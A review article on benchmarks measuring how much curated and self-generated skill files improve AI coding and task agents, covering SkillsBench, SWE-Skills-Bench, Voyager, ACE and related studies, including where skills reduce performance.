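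### When the agent didn't need help

With GPT-5.4 in Codex, SkillAudit's average score rose from 76.3% of checklist items to 94.6%. The average conceals a wide spread:

| Score without the skill | Number of tasks | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 93 | +64.8 points |
| 50% to 80% | 166 | +26.9 points |
| Above 80% | 384 | +3.4 points |

Skills can't add much where the agent already does well. Across the six combinations of model and harness, those that scored higher without skills tended to gain less from them, with a correlation of −0.90. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* attributes this to a ceiling effect, which is surely part of the explanation.

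Part of the gain in the bottom group also comes from how the tasks were grouped. Each task had one run per condition, and the table groups tasks by the result of the run without the skill. A task lands in the bottom group partly because that run went badly, and a second run would tend to go better even without the skill. The gain is measured from the same run, so an unluckily low score also inflates the gain. An extra run without the skill, used only to group the tasks, would remove this bias.

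On average, runs with a skill also took about 13% longer and used about 24% more input tokens, not counting text the provider had recently processed. For the 384 tasks in the top group, an average gain of 3.4 points may not justify the extra time and tokens.

A skill can lose its value without anyone editing it. When Kevin and colleagues changed the model in Codex, GPT-5.5 scored much higher without skills, so skills raised its score by less, although the work remained good. They recommend retesting skills after each model update.

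### Judging a skill without running it

Paired runs are slow and expensive, so judging a skill from its text would be convenient. *SkillCT* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored 4,098 public skills on nine qualities. Three depend only on the text: completeness, conciseness, and agreement between description and contents. Four concern how models respond to the skill: whether different models plan similar work, whether rewording the request changes the plan, how the agent handles unsuitable requests, and efficiency. Two rely on human judgement: whether the steps serve the stated aim and whether the skill covers a sensible amount of work.

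For a new skill, Sun and colleagues calculate the first three scores directly. They predict the other six by averaging the scores of the eight skills with the most similar wording, giving closer matches more weight. They tested the predictions against full assessments of 820 held-back skills. The rank correlations (1 would mean a perfect match in order) ranged from 0.25 for agreement between models to 0.72 for handling unsuitable requests. The average was 0.43, compared with 0.16 for using the average for the skill's category. The predictions are accurate enough to pick out skills for a closer look, but not to replace running them.

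Human raters disagreed with the full assessment on some points. Across 140 skills, they gave an average score of 0.92 for how well a skill's description matched its contents, while the formula, which counts shared words, gave 0.57. For unsuitable requests, the raters gave 0.55 because the skills often lacked explicit limits, while the full assessment gave 0.92 because the models usually refused such requests anyway.

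None of the nine scores compares an agent's performance with and without the skill. Sun and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the scores matter. When they revised skills to score higher, average task success rose from 89.6% to 96.0%. But they compared old and new versions of the skills, so the result doesn't show how either version compares with having no skill.

In ACES, Kevin and colleagues compared the live lift of 62 skills with two scores based on the skills' documents, one from about fifty fixed rules and one from a model judge. The correlations were −0.02 and −0.03, so neither score helped predict which skills would improve an agent's work. Scanning the documents can catch a missing field or a vague description, but finding out whether a skill helps requires running it.

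### Adding a library and a memory

In ordinary use, an agent may have to choose a skill from a library and may remember earlier jobs. *SkillBuffBench* describes an experiment that covers both. Each task has three conditions: no skill, a curated skill that a person selected for the task, and automatic choice from an installed library. The prompt is identical in all three and names no skill. If the scores were 40%, 60% and 50%, the curated skill would add 20 percentage points, and the agent would lose 10 of those points by having to choose for itself.

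The researchers plan to run every condition with memory off and again with memory on. With memory off, each run starts in a new session and working folder, with no access to earlier history or caches. With memory on, the agent may use what it remembers from earlier successes. A skill might add 20 points for an agent with no memory and almost nothing for one that remembers doing the job. An office that repeats the same work every week would then have little need for the skill.

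The design also separates the effect of the model from that of the harness. Eleven models will each run in four harnesses with the same set of tools. The experiment will total 3,168 runs, with three repeats of each of four tasks. Programs do all the grading, and most work can earn partial credit. However, in a task that asks the agent to identify a crystal from its X-ray pattern and measure its structure, an answer for the wrong crystal scores zero even if it fits the pattern well. To prevent agents from looking up answers, the test environment blocks the internet except for services the task needs.

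The plan has no placebo condition. The rules forbid skills that contain answers, but some of the skills are the private property of the experts who contributed them. Outsiders can't check those skills and will have to trust that someone enforced the rules.

The November 2026 version contains no results because the runs were still in progress, and none seem to have appeared since. The main weakness for now is that there are only four tasks. The researchers intend to calculate their intervals with 10,000 bootstrap samples, but drawing four tasks from four with replacement gives only 35 different combinations. The intervals will provide little evidence about other kinds of work until the researchers add more tasks, which they plan to do.

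## How much skills help, and when they harm

SkillsBench remains the main measurement of how much curated skills help, since *SkillBuffBench* is unfinished. Li and colleagues selected its current 87 tasks from 400 submitted by 142 contributors. They estimate that a human specialist would need less than an hour for six tasks, one to four hours for 53, and longer for the other 28.

### The SkillsBench results

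Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations of model and harness improved. The harness is OpenHands unless the table names another.

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Gemini CLI) | 36.0% | 60.8% | +24.8 |
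| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | +25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | +8.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 54.0% | +20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | +23.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | +19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | +7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 47.2% | +13.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% | 44.7% | +17.2 |
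| Grok 4.3 | 22.8% | 41.7% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | +11.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | +16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 |

The average normalized gain is 25.5%, so skills removed about a quarter of the failures. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the benchmark's February 2026 version, reports a similar average gain of 16.2 points for that version, which had 84 tasks and seven combinations.

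Cheng and colleagues later ran the same 87 tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. Skills again helped in every combination, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. The only combination in both studies, GPT-5.5 in Codex, gained 19.7 points in the original and 11.9 in the later one. The later study's prompt told the agent to use the skills, so it is unlikely that the gain was smaller because the agent overlooked them. Skills seem to help reliably, but how much they help evidently depends on details of the set-up.

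Gains also varied by domain:

| Domain | Gain | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | +28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | +24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | +18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | +15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | +14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | +12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
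| Software engineering | +11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | +9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think skills help most where training data contains little of the necessary procedure, and least in fields such as programming that models already know well. This is plausible, but each domain has five to sixteen tasks, so a few unusual ones can change how the domains rank.

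### Where the largest gains come from

The ten tasks with the largest gains improved by 67 points on average and accounted for nearly half of the benchmark's total gain. The other 77 improved by about 10 points on average.

Two of the large gains show what a skill is for. One task was to compare quarterly reports that a hedge fund had filed with the US financial regulator. No agent passed without a skill. With a skill that explained where the filings are, how they are laid out and how to compare two quarters, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. On another task, agents loaded the data correctly but didn't know how to create an Excel pivot table with code. A skill that listed the steps raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 40.7%.

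Other large gains are harder to interpret. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* identifies three tasks whose verifiers enforce a rule or definition that appears in the skill but not in the prompt. One task asks for the distance from an earthquake to a plate boundary, and its verifier accepts only answers within 10 metres of the reference answer, about 3,878 km. That answer depends on a particular map projection, specified only in the skill. The usual method, which measures distance over a sphere, gives 3,553 km, and the verifier rejects it. Li and colleagues describe an agent that answered 3,562 km and attribute the error to a wrong boundary coordinate. The agent's answer is so close to the spherical distance that it may have just used the usual method.

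All three tasks are in natural science and among the ten largest gains. Excluding them lowers the gain for natural science from 28.8 to about 18.6 points, and the benchmark's average gain from 16.6 to about 14.8. That probably overcorrects, because the three skills also contain useful procedures. Prompts that state the missing rules were written as part of the audit, but the agents haven't been rerun with them.

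*SkillsBench Review* objects that contributors wrote many skills alongside the tasks. For example, the script in the hedge-fund skill compared the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as in the task. Li and colleagues require skills to be independent of the tasks, but their checks seem to have missed this one.

According to the review, the tasks also may not represent professional work. Contributors earned co-authorship of the paper, which appeals more to graduate students than to nurses or lawyers. Every task needs an answer that a program can check, which rules out work such as judging whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. The February version had no legal tasks and only two in healthcare, the domain with its largest reported gain. The benchmark doesn't account for how often people do each task, although skills are most worth writing for recurring work. These are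 good reasons not to expect a 16.6-point gain in ordinary office work.

### One skill or many, short or long

Tasks with one to three skills gained more than tasks with four or more, and tasks with very long skills gained almost nothing. Li and colleagues define length as the total text of all SKILL.md files supplied for a task.

| Group | Gain | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
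| One skill | +18.0 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 23 |
| Two or three skills | +19.0 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 43 |
| Four or more skills | +10.1 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 21 |
| Compact (shortest quarter) | +19.0 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 22 |
| Standard (next quarter) | +21.5 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 22 |
| Detailed | +14.5 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 38 |
| Comprehensive (longest 5%) | +0.7 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. But the groups contain different tasks, so the table can't show the effect of removing or shortening a skill. A task that needs five skills probably has more steps that can go wrong. Tasks with more skills also tend to have more text, so the patterns for skill count and text length may partly be the same pattern. The comprehensive group has only five tasks. If one of them had gained 50 points more, the group's average gain would be 10.7 instead of 0.7.

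A better test keeps the task the same and changes the skills. Cheng and colleagues did this for 41 tasks with at least three skills each, adding instructions on how to combine the skills. The most detailed instructions listed which files each step needs and produces. They raised pass rates by 6.5 to 11.4 points over the same skills without such instructions, and by 21 to 27 points on the 11 tasks with five or six skills.

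One of these tasks was to read dates and totals from photographed receipts and put them in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 in Codex failed all three attempts with the skills alone and passed all three with the plan, which required it to save the recognised text before extracting the fields. In one attempt, it went back to the saved text, corrected the fields and rebuilt the spreadsheet. The researchers wrote each task's plan by hand, so it may have contained part of the solution. Still, the results suggest that agents do poorly with large sets of skills partly because they have trouble coordinating them, and that removing skills isn't the only remedy.

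The evidence for shortening skills is weaker. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports an experiment on curated skills. The success rate and the cost both held steady when a program cut text without rewriting sentences, but the success rate fell by 5.0 to 13.3 points when a language model rewrote the skills more briefly. On the small model in the test, the original skills were cheapest and came within two points of the best success rate. A team with a long skill that works therefore has little reason to ask a model to condense it.

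### The 13 tasks that got worse

Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared the records of runs with and without skills and sorted nine of these 13 tasks into three patterns.

| What went wrong | Tasks and changes in points |
|---|---|
| A heavy method crowded out a simpler one | Adaptive cruise control (−5.6), industrial process control (−5.6), estimating a camera's motion (−1.9) |
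| The skill displaced a better approach that the agent would have taken | Exam scheduling (−7.4), correlating economic trends (−5.6), translating Python into Scala (−1.9) |
| The skill required a method that the agent couldn't debug | Grouping clouds on Mars (−5.6), two security tasks (−7.4 and −3.7) |

Measurements in the audit of SkillsBench illustrate these explanations. The exam-scheduling skill formulates the problem with about 245,000 yes-or-no variables and 979,000 constraints, while the reference solution improves a draft timetable step by step. In the Mars task, the skill's method of measuring distance takes 1.67 seconds per round of clustering, compared with 0.027 seconds for the reference solution. Across all the settings the task requires the agent to try, the totals are about 24 minutes and 23 seconds, respectively. In the later of the audit's two sets of runs, agents also ran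 out of time slightly more often with skills (9.0% of runs) than without them (7.1%).

It is less certain that these skills did any harm. The largest loss is only four runs out of 54. The audit, which used an overlapping collection of public runs, found statistically significant gains on 26 of 83 tasks and significant losses on none. The Mars skill seemed to help by 38.1 points in seven early combinations and to hurt by 28.2 points in 13 later ones, although its files had not changed.

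The runs don't prove the skills harmless either. With three attempts per condition, the test could reliably detect harm only if a skill lowered a task's pass rate by about 24 points or more. The auditors therefore selected cases where a skill appeared to hurt a particular combination and checked them against runs they had held back. The average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9, much as regression to the mean would predict, but the 95% interval for the smaller loss was 2.7 to 16.8 points, which excludes zero. Some of the harm seems to be real, although technical faults shared by several runs could also contribute.

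The same caution applies to Cheng and colleagues' finding that skills helped some combinations and hurt others on 32 of the 87 tasks. With nine combinations and three attempts each, chance would produce many such mixed results. Their records of individual runs, such as the exam-scheduling attempts that timed out, are better evidence of harm than the count of split tasks.

### Public skills in ordinary software work

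*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no average benefit from skills. The benchmark pairs each of 98 public software skills with a real GitHub project. A model read each skill and wrote ten tasks that should exercise it, along with automated tests. Four combinations of model and harness attempted all 980 tasks, once with the skill and once without. The average share of tests passed was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them.

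The researchers invoked each skill by name, so the agents can't have overlooked them. In 69% of the 3,920 pairs of runs, the agent got exactly the same result both times.

Four skills had a statistically significant benefit, two did significant harm, and the other 92 had no significant effect. These counts are weak evidence on their own, because 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold could produce about five significant results by chance even if no skill had any effect.

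The records are more convincing for individual skills. `viper-configuration`, which covers a library for reading program settings, raised the share of tests passed from 59.6% to 77.3%. The agent used the library in all 40 runs with the skill, but in half of the runs without it, the agent wrote its own settings code, which often broke. `asyncio-patterns`, a skill for Python programs that do several things at once, lowered the share from 83.2% to 66.2% and hurt results in all four combinations.

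Relevant content can also hurt. One task asked for four files in the folder `ci/`. The skill `github-actions-templates` contained a template for almost exactly the right kind of file, but the template's first line placed the file in `.github/workflows/`. The agent followed the template instead of the request and failed 14 of 16 tests. It had passed all 16 without the skill. Misplaced or missing files also occurred in a third of the 118 worst losses. Han and colleagues advise skill writers to avoid templates with fixed paths and values, which seems sensible for any skill used in more than one project.

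### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Domain explains only part of the difference. Software engineering is one of the SkillsBench domains where skills helped less, but they still raised scores there by 11.6 points.

The benefit also depends on where the skills come from. On the 23 tasks that Cheng and colleagues used to compare alternative skills, the benchmark's own skills raised the pass rate by 10.1 points on average, and the most relevant marketplace skills raised it by 4.8. With the weakest of the three models, the marketplace skills lowered the pass rate by 2.9 points.

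The agents in SWE-Skills-Bench also had less room to improve. In a third of the pairs, they passed every test both with and without the skill. Their starting score was 76.6%, compared with 33.9% in SkillsBench, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. An agent that passes 15 of 16 tests scores 94% in SWE-Skills-Bench and usually fails outright in SkillsBench. High starting scores also don't fully explain why 92 skills had no significant effect. Of those skills, 35 had a starting score below 80%, and 20 of those 35 changed the score by less than two points.

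The wording of the tasks probably matters as much. Each SWE-Skills-Bench task lists its acceptance criteria and the files to change, so the prompt already contains much of what a skill might add. SkillsBench favours tasks that are much easier with a skill. It therefore measures how much well-matched expertise can help an agent that lacks it, while SWE-Skills-Bench measures how much a typical public skill adds to a well-specified programming job. A team that installs popular programming skills should expect results closer to those from SWE-Skills-Bench.

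### Can a skill replace a larger model?

Li and colleagues report that smaller models with skills can match larger models without them. In their example, MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of attempts with skills, while GLM 5.1 passed 32.7% and MiniMax M3 passed 29.7% without skills. The lead over GLM 5.1 is well within the margin of error, which is about six points for each figure.

Skills sometimes let a weaker model match a stronger model from the same family that has no skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with skills slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 without them, but GPT-5.4 Mini with skills closed only about half of its gap with GPT-5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite closed about a quarter of its gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When both models had skills, the stronger one remained well ahead in all three families. Anyone who has a skill can give it to either model, so the practical reason to choose the smaller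 one is price. GPT-5.4 Mini with skills passed 41.4% of attempts at an average cost of $0.30, while GPT-5.5 without skills passed 51.5% at $1.73.

*WikiSkill* (2026) presents a method for building skills from an agent's experience. In its experiments, good skills allowed some small models to outperform much larger models that had none, but stronger models could benefit more from the method.

Weak models can fail even when the skill contains what they need. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, ran seven models on 607 tasks and found that skills gave every model a small average gain, with no clear pattern by model strength. They then selected 103 cases in which skills helped stronger models much more than weak ones. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs on these cases, the agent broke a requirement stated in the skill. Some agents stopped after one or two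 tool calls, and others treated an example in the skill as the current task.

The three weak models scored 5.1 to 14.1 points higher after a stronger model, Kimi K3, rewrote the skills. Kimi K3 made each requirement more explicit, separated examples from the task and added a final check. The weakest model, Gemma-4-E4B, improved the most, but its score was still poor, rising from 2.9% to 17.0%.

In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation: a strong model fills in steps that the skill leaves out, and a weak one doesn't. Adapting the skills improved weak agents' results and helped the strong agent too. A skill meant for a weak model is therefore worth testing on that model, because success with a stronger one may hide gaps in the instructions.

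### Do gains shrink as models improve?

Across the 18 combinations in SkillsBench, the correlation between the pass rate without skills and the gain from skills, calculated from the published table, is about zero. The weakest model gained the least, the largest gains were among mid-range models, and gains among the strongest models varied widely.

Other studies point in different directions:

- *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, notes that several studies report larger relative gains for weaker models. It treats this as a hypothesis because the studies used different harnesses and defined gains differently.
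- In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test on investment work, GPT-4.1 gained 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the newer GPT-5.4 only 0.091. But the small model Phi-4 used up its allowed turns on almost every task and got nothing from the skills.
- Cheng and colleagues found the reverse. GPT-5.5 gained 3.5 to 8.4 points more than the much weaker Qwen3.5-27B in every harness.
- *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* reports no reliable difference between small models, standard frontier models and models set to reason at length.

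The measured benefit of skills can also depend on the scoring rule. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), every model gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points when partial work earned credit. When only complete success counted, stronger models gained much more than weaker ones, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 between the starting score and the gain. A skill may help a weak model with several steps, but under this rule the model still fails the task if it gets any other step wrong.

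These results would make sense if a skill helps most when a model lacks the procedure but can carry it out. One of Han and colleagues' cases fits this explanation. A skill for testing JavaScript code raised GPT-5.4-mini's score in Codex by 41 points, mainly because it led the agent to install the project's testing tools. The other three combinations usually installed them without the skill and showed no consistent gain from it. As models improve, they should need fewer skills of this kind. Skills that record local rules, such as an office's practice of writing its cost centre in the "reference" box, should stay useful for longer because even a better model cannot infer those rules.

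Few results cover the newest models. Yang and colleagues' 607-task comparison includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are newer than any model in SkillsBench, and both gained a little from skills on average.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) covers two GPT-6 models in a system where agents store their experience as skills and retrieve it later. GPT-6 Sol retrieved 0.5 to 0.6 skills per prompt and GPT-6 Luna retrieved 1.2 to 1.9. The older open-weight model gpt-oss-120b retrieved 6.4 to 7.1 and gained more from improvements to the library. About a quarter of the skills that Sol retrieved suggested something new to try, compared with just over half for gpt-oss-120b. Most of the other retrieved skills helped protect a solution that already worked. Retrieval counts don't show whether the newer models need less help or are passing over useful skills.

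SkillBuffBench's planned runs include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. These runs should measure the effect of curated skills more directly, though at first on only four scientific tasks.

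## Skills that agents write for themselves

Someone has to write each curated skill and update it when the work changes, and an agent could in principle do both. Suppose the research office has no survey-cleaning skill. Its agent blanks out every 99 in last year's export, including the age of a 99-year-old respondent. A colleague points out the mistake and the agent fixes the file. Unless the lesson is saved, next year's agent will probably repeat the mistake.

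### From one correction to a stored skill

Jiang and colleagues describe the life of a skill in seven stages, from noticing a recurring task to updating or retiring the skill. For the survey agent, the loop could run like this:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. It gets feedback, here from a colleague. A verifier or an error message could also provide it.
3. It extracts a procedure: blank out 99 everywhere except in the age column.
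4. It checks the procedure, ideally on a different export.
5. It stores the procedure as a skill, with a description.
6. Next year, the same agent or another one finds the skill and follows it.
7. If the office starts using 999 for refused answers, the agent revises or deletes the skill.

Extracting a general procedure from a correction is hard. Suppose an agent cleaning survey data treats every 99 as a refused answer, and is then corrected because respondent 412 really is 99 years old. Recording only that respondent's age won't help with next year's data, but a rule never to change a 99 would leave refused answers in place. The agent also can't tell from a single correction whether 99 could be a real value in another column, such as years of residence.

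### Voyager's library of programs

Voyager, the Minecraft agent, ran most of this loop (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). Minecraft has no fixed goal, but players usually gather materials and craft better and better tools. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed tasks suited to what the agent could already do and wrote a program for each one.

GPT-4 then improved the program using three kinds of feedback. The game reported what was missing, for example that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks. The program interpreter reported errors, such as a request for an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the agent had completed the task and, if not, suggested what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

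Voyager stored a program only after a second instance of GPT-4 had approved the result. GPT-3.5, a smaller model, wrote a description of the program, and the library indexed the program by the description's embedding vector. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafted a general suggestion for solving it. The library used that suggestion and the latest feedback from the game to find the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 could use to build new ones.

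To test the library, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks, with a limit of 50 rounds of prompting per attempt. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets.

| Task | Voyager without its library | Voyager with its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
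|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (2 of 3) | 19 (3 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 30 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 27 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | none |
| Compass | 26 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

AutoGPT, another agent of the time, failed every attempt without Voyager's library but did better with it, so the stored programs were useful outside the system that wrote them. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts even without the library, so having it mainly saved time. In the original experiment, the library made little difference for wooden and stone tools. It cut the rounds needed for iron tools from 29 to 21, and only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one run of three. The samples are small, but it makes sense that the library matters more for tools that depend on many earlier steps.

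Minecraft suits agents that write their own skills because crafting recipes are the same in every world and a program that tries to craft a nonexistent axe fails immediately. Mistakes can be harder to detect in data cleaning, where a program that blanks out every value of 99, including valid ones, still runs without an error.

### Playbooks that grow by small edits

Written advice is easier to damage than a library of separate programs, especially if a model rewrites the whole text after every task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, which it calls context collapse. In AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, an agent had accumulated 18,282 tokens of advice by step 60, and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the advice to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no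 accumulated advice.

They also describe brevity bias, a slower problem in which a model that repeatedly optimises a prompt tends to end up with something short and generic, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Agent Skills warns human authors about the same kind of empty advice.

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) avoids full rewrites by storing advice as a playbook of separate items. Each item has an identifier, a short lesson, and two counters for how often it was helpful or harmful. The work is divided into three roles:

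- The Generator attempts a task and marks which items helped or misled it.
- The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons from what went right and wrong.
- The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or changed items.

An ordinary program then merges the changes into the playbook, so adding one item can't erase the others. The system also removes near-duplicates by comparing the items' vectors, either after each update or only when the playbook no longer fits in the context. In a survey playbook, the item about 99 would stay word for word when the agent added one about duplicate respondents.

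Zhang, Hu and their colleagues report that ACE beat rival methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles in these tests, so the gains didn't come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. In AppWorld, ACE could learn from the results of running its code, without access to correct answers.

A playbook of this kind is closer to an always-loaded instruction file than to a skill, since it enters the context as a system prompt or as memory. But the same editing method would suit a SKILL.md file. It protects lessons from accidental deletion whether they are true or false. The "harmful" counter helps with false lessons only if the agent can tell that an item contributed to a mistake.

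### Writing a skill before attempting the task

Voyager and ACE both learn from attempts. An agent can also write a skill from what the model already knows, which Li and colleagues tested on SkillsBench. In one session, an agent read the task, inspected the files and wrote skills using skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills. It was told not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only the generated skills.

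| Model and harness | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1) | 61.2% (+18.2) |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3) | 66.5% (+19.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

Li and colleagues read the records of some of the most extreme results and found three causes:

- **Agents never found the skills.** In 10 of 12 runs examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent didn't list, open or mention them.
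- **Writing took the place of the task.** In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial. In a task that required converting a 3D model, the agent made and checked a correct file while preparing its skill, but put it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended while it was still writing SKILL.md.
- **The skills contained confident errors.** A skill for analysing a 3D scan claimed that the coordinates were in millimetres and supplied a script to convert them. Two agents ran the script without questioning it, and their answers for the object's mass were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warned against this very assumption.

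The millimetre case is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the verifier to accept that interpretation too.

The audit explains the lack of improvement better than it explains the drop in scores. An agent that never opens a skill should do about as well as an agent without one, not 11 points worse. Missing runs may account for a little of the drop. Of 261 planned runs per configuration, three are missing for Claude Code, three for Codex and eight for Gemini CLI. If the published rates count these as failures, they lower the scores by up to 1.1 points for Claude Code and Codex and 3.1 for Gemini CLI. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the loss was only 1.3 points. The results are good evidence that these skills couldn't replace curated ones, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

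### Four ways to generate a skill

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. The benchmark has 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, with a total of 100 variations that differ in data, numbers or wording. A model writes skills after seeing one variation of a task, and an agent then uses them on every variation of that task. Six models wrote skills using four methods, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out all the tasks.

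| Method | How the model writes the skills | Average pass rate | Share of skills used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | | 10.2% | |
| One-shot | Once, with no attempt at the task | 30.4% | 71% |
| Self-feedback | Attempts the task, reviews the attempt and revises | 31.1% | 67% |
| Teacher feedback | Questions a teacher after failed attempts, up to twice | 27.5% | 60% |
| Skill Creator | Analyses the task and its edge cases, writes, then runs automated checks | 27.3% | 84% |
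| Human-written | | 74.5% | 88% |

Agents scored higher with skills from all 24 combinations of writing model and method than without skills. Each method was the best for at least one model, and stronger models didn't reliably write better skills. Skills written in one shot by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, closing about 45% of the gap between the scores with no skill and with human-written skills. That gap probably slightly overstates the advantage of human-written skills, because the researchers kept only task variations that an agent had solved at least once with the human-written skill.

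The benefit also depended on the kind of work. On three tasks involving schedules, offer letters and court forms, agents without skills never succeeded, while the four methods averaged between 31% and 54%. But on two tasks in the "utilities" category, organising messy files and running a temperature simulation, agents did worse with each of the four methods than without skills.

The generated skills failed mainly because they left things out. On average they contained about 40% of the key points needed for a task, compared with 93% for the human-written skills. Almost none of them included a script, while about a third of the human-written ones did. Agents did about as well on new variations of a task as on the original example, so overfitting wasn't the main problem.

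More rounds of revision helped only when they gave the model new information. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote skills for the schedule and document tasks, accuracy rose after one round of self-review and then fell sharply. With a teacher, it kept rising through the fourth round. Zhong and colleagues conclude that outside feedback drives improvement and that self-review alone leads to drift. This is plausible, but the longer test covered only three tasks and one writing model. When all six models wrote skills for the same tasks with fewer rounds, the teacher method averaged 30.9%, compared with 53.5% for self-review. The teacher could also see the human-written skill, which wouldn't exist for a job that nobody had documented.

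### Carrying lessons to different tasks

A skill is more valuable if it also helps with related tasks. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 180 tasks in 30 families. The six tasks in each family share a procedure, such as retrieving every page of results from an online service. The agent learns on three of them. In a separate call, the model receives a summary of the attempt and the verifier's feedback, and decides whether to write a skill, revise one or leave the library unchanged.

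The library is then frozen, and the agent faces three harder tasks. In one, the need for the skill is buried in a broader request. Another has a shortcut that passes only shallow checks, and the last requires the agent to combine several skills. Without skills, ten models averaged 34.7% on these tasks.

| What the agent had | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| Skills written before any attempt | −2.6 |
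| Skills written after the first attempt and revised after failures | −2.6 |
| Skills updated after every attempt | +0.4 |
| Curated but deliberately incomplete skills, never revised | −2.4 |
| The same curated skills, updated after every attempt | +0.8 |
| Summaries of earlier attempts, with no skills | +2.9 |

Each model attempted 90 harder tasks, so even the largest of these changes amounts to fewer than three tasks per model. The changes are too small to show that self-written skills do harm, but the skills clearly had no large benefit. The curated skills did no better, so poor writing by the models can't fully explain the result.

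The summaries of earlier attempts did best on average. Lei and colleagues conclude that turning an attempt into a skill discards details that matter later. Requiring every update to add or change a script, reference or template made the self-written libraries larger, but the average pass rate was 1.1 points lower than with no skills. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate fell from 35.6% to 27.8%. The agents evidently had trouble telling which details were worth keeping.

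### A skill library or a good memory?

An agent that remembers earlier tasks may need skills less. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a skill library adds to that memory. It has five streams of 100 tasks in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work, ordered roughly from easy to hard. After each task, the agent reads its score and the grader's feedback, and can create or change skills before the next one.

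In 13 of 15 combinations of model and subject, agents had a higher average score when they worked through a stream of tasks than when they started each task afresh. The researchers also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three subjects under a condition where the agent kept its earlier context and feedback but couldn't change its skill library. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.469 when every task started afresh, 0.585 with earlier context and feedback alone, and 0.582 when the agent also maintained skills.

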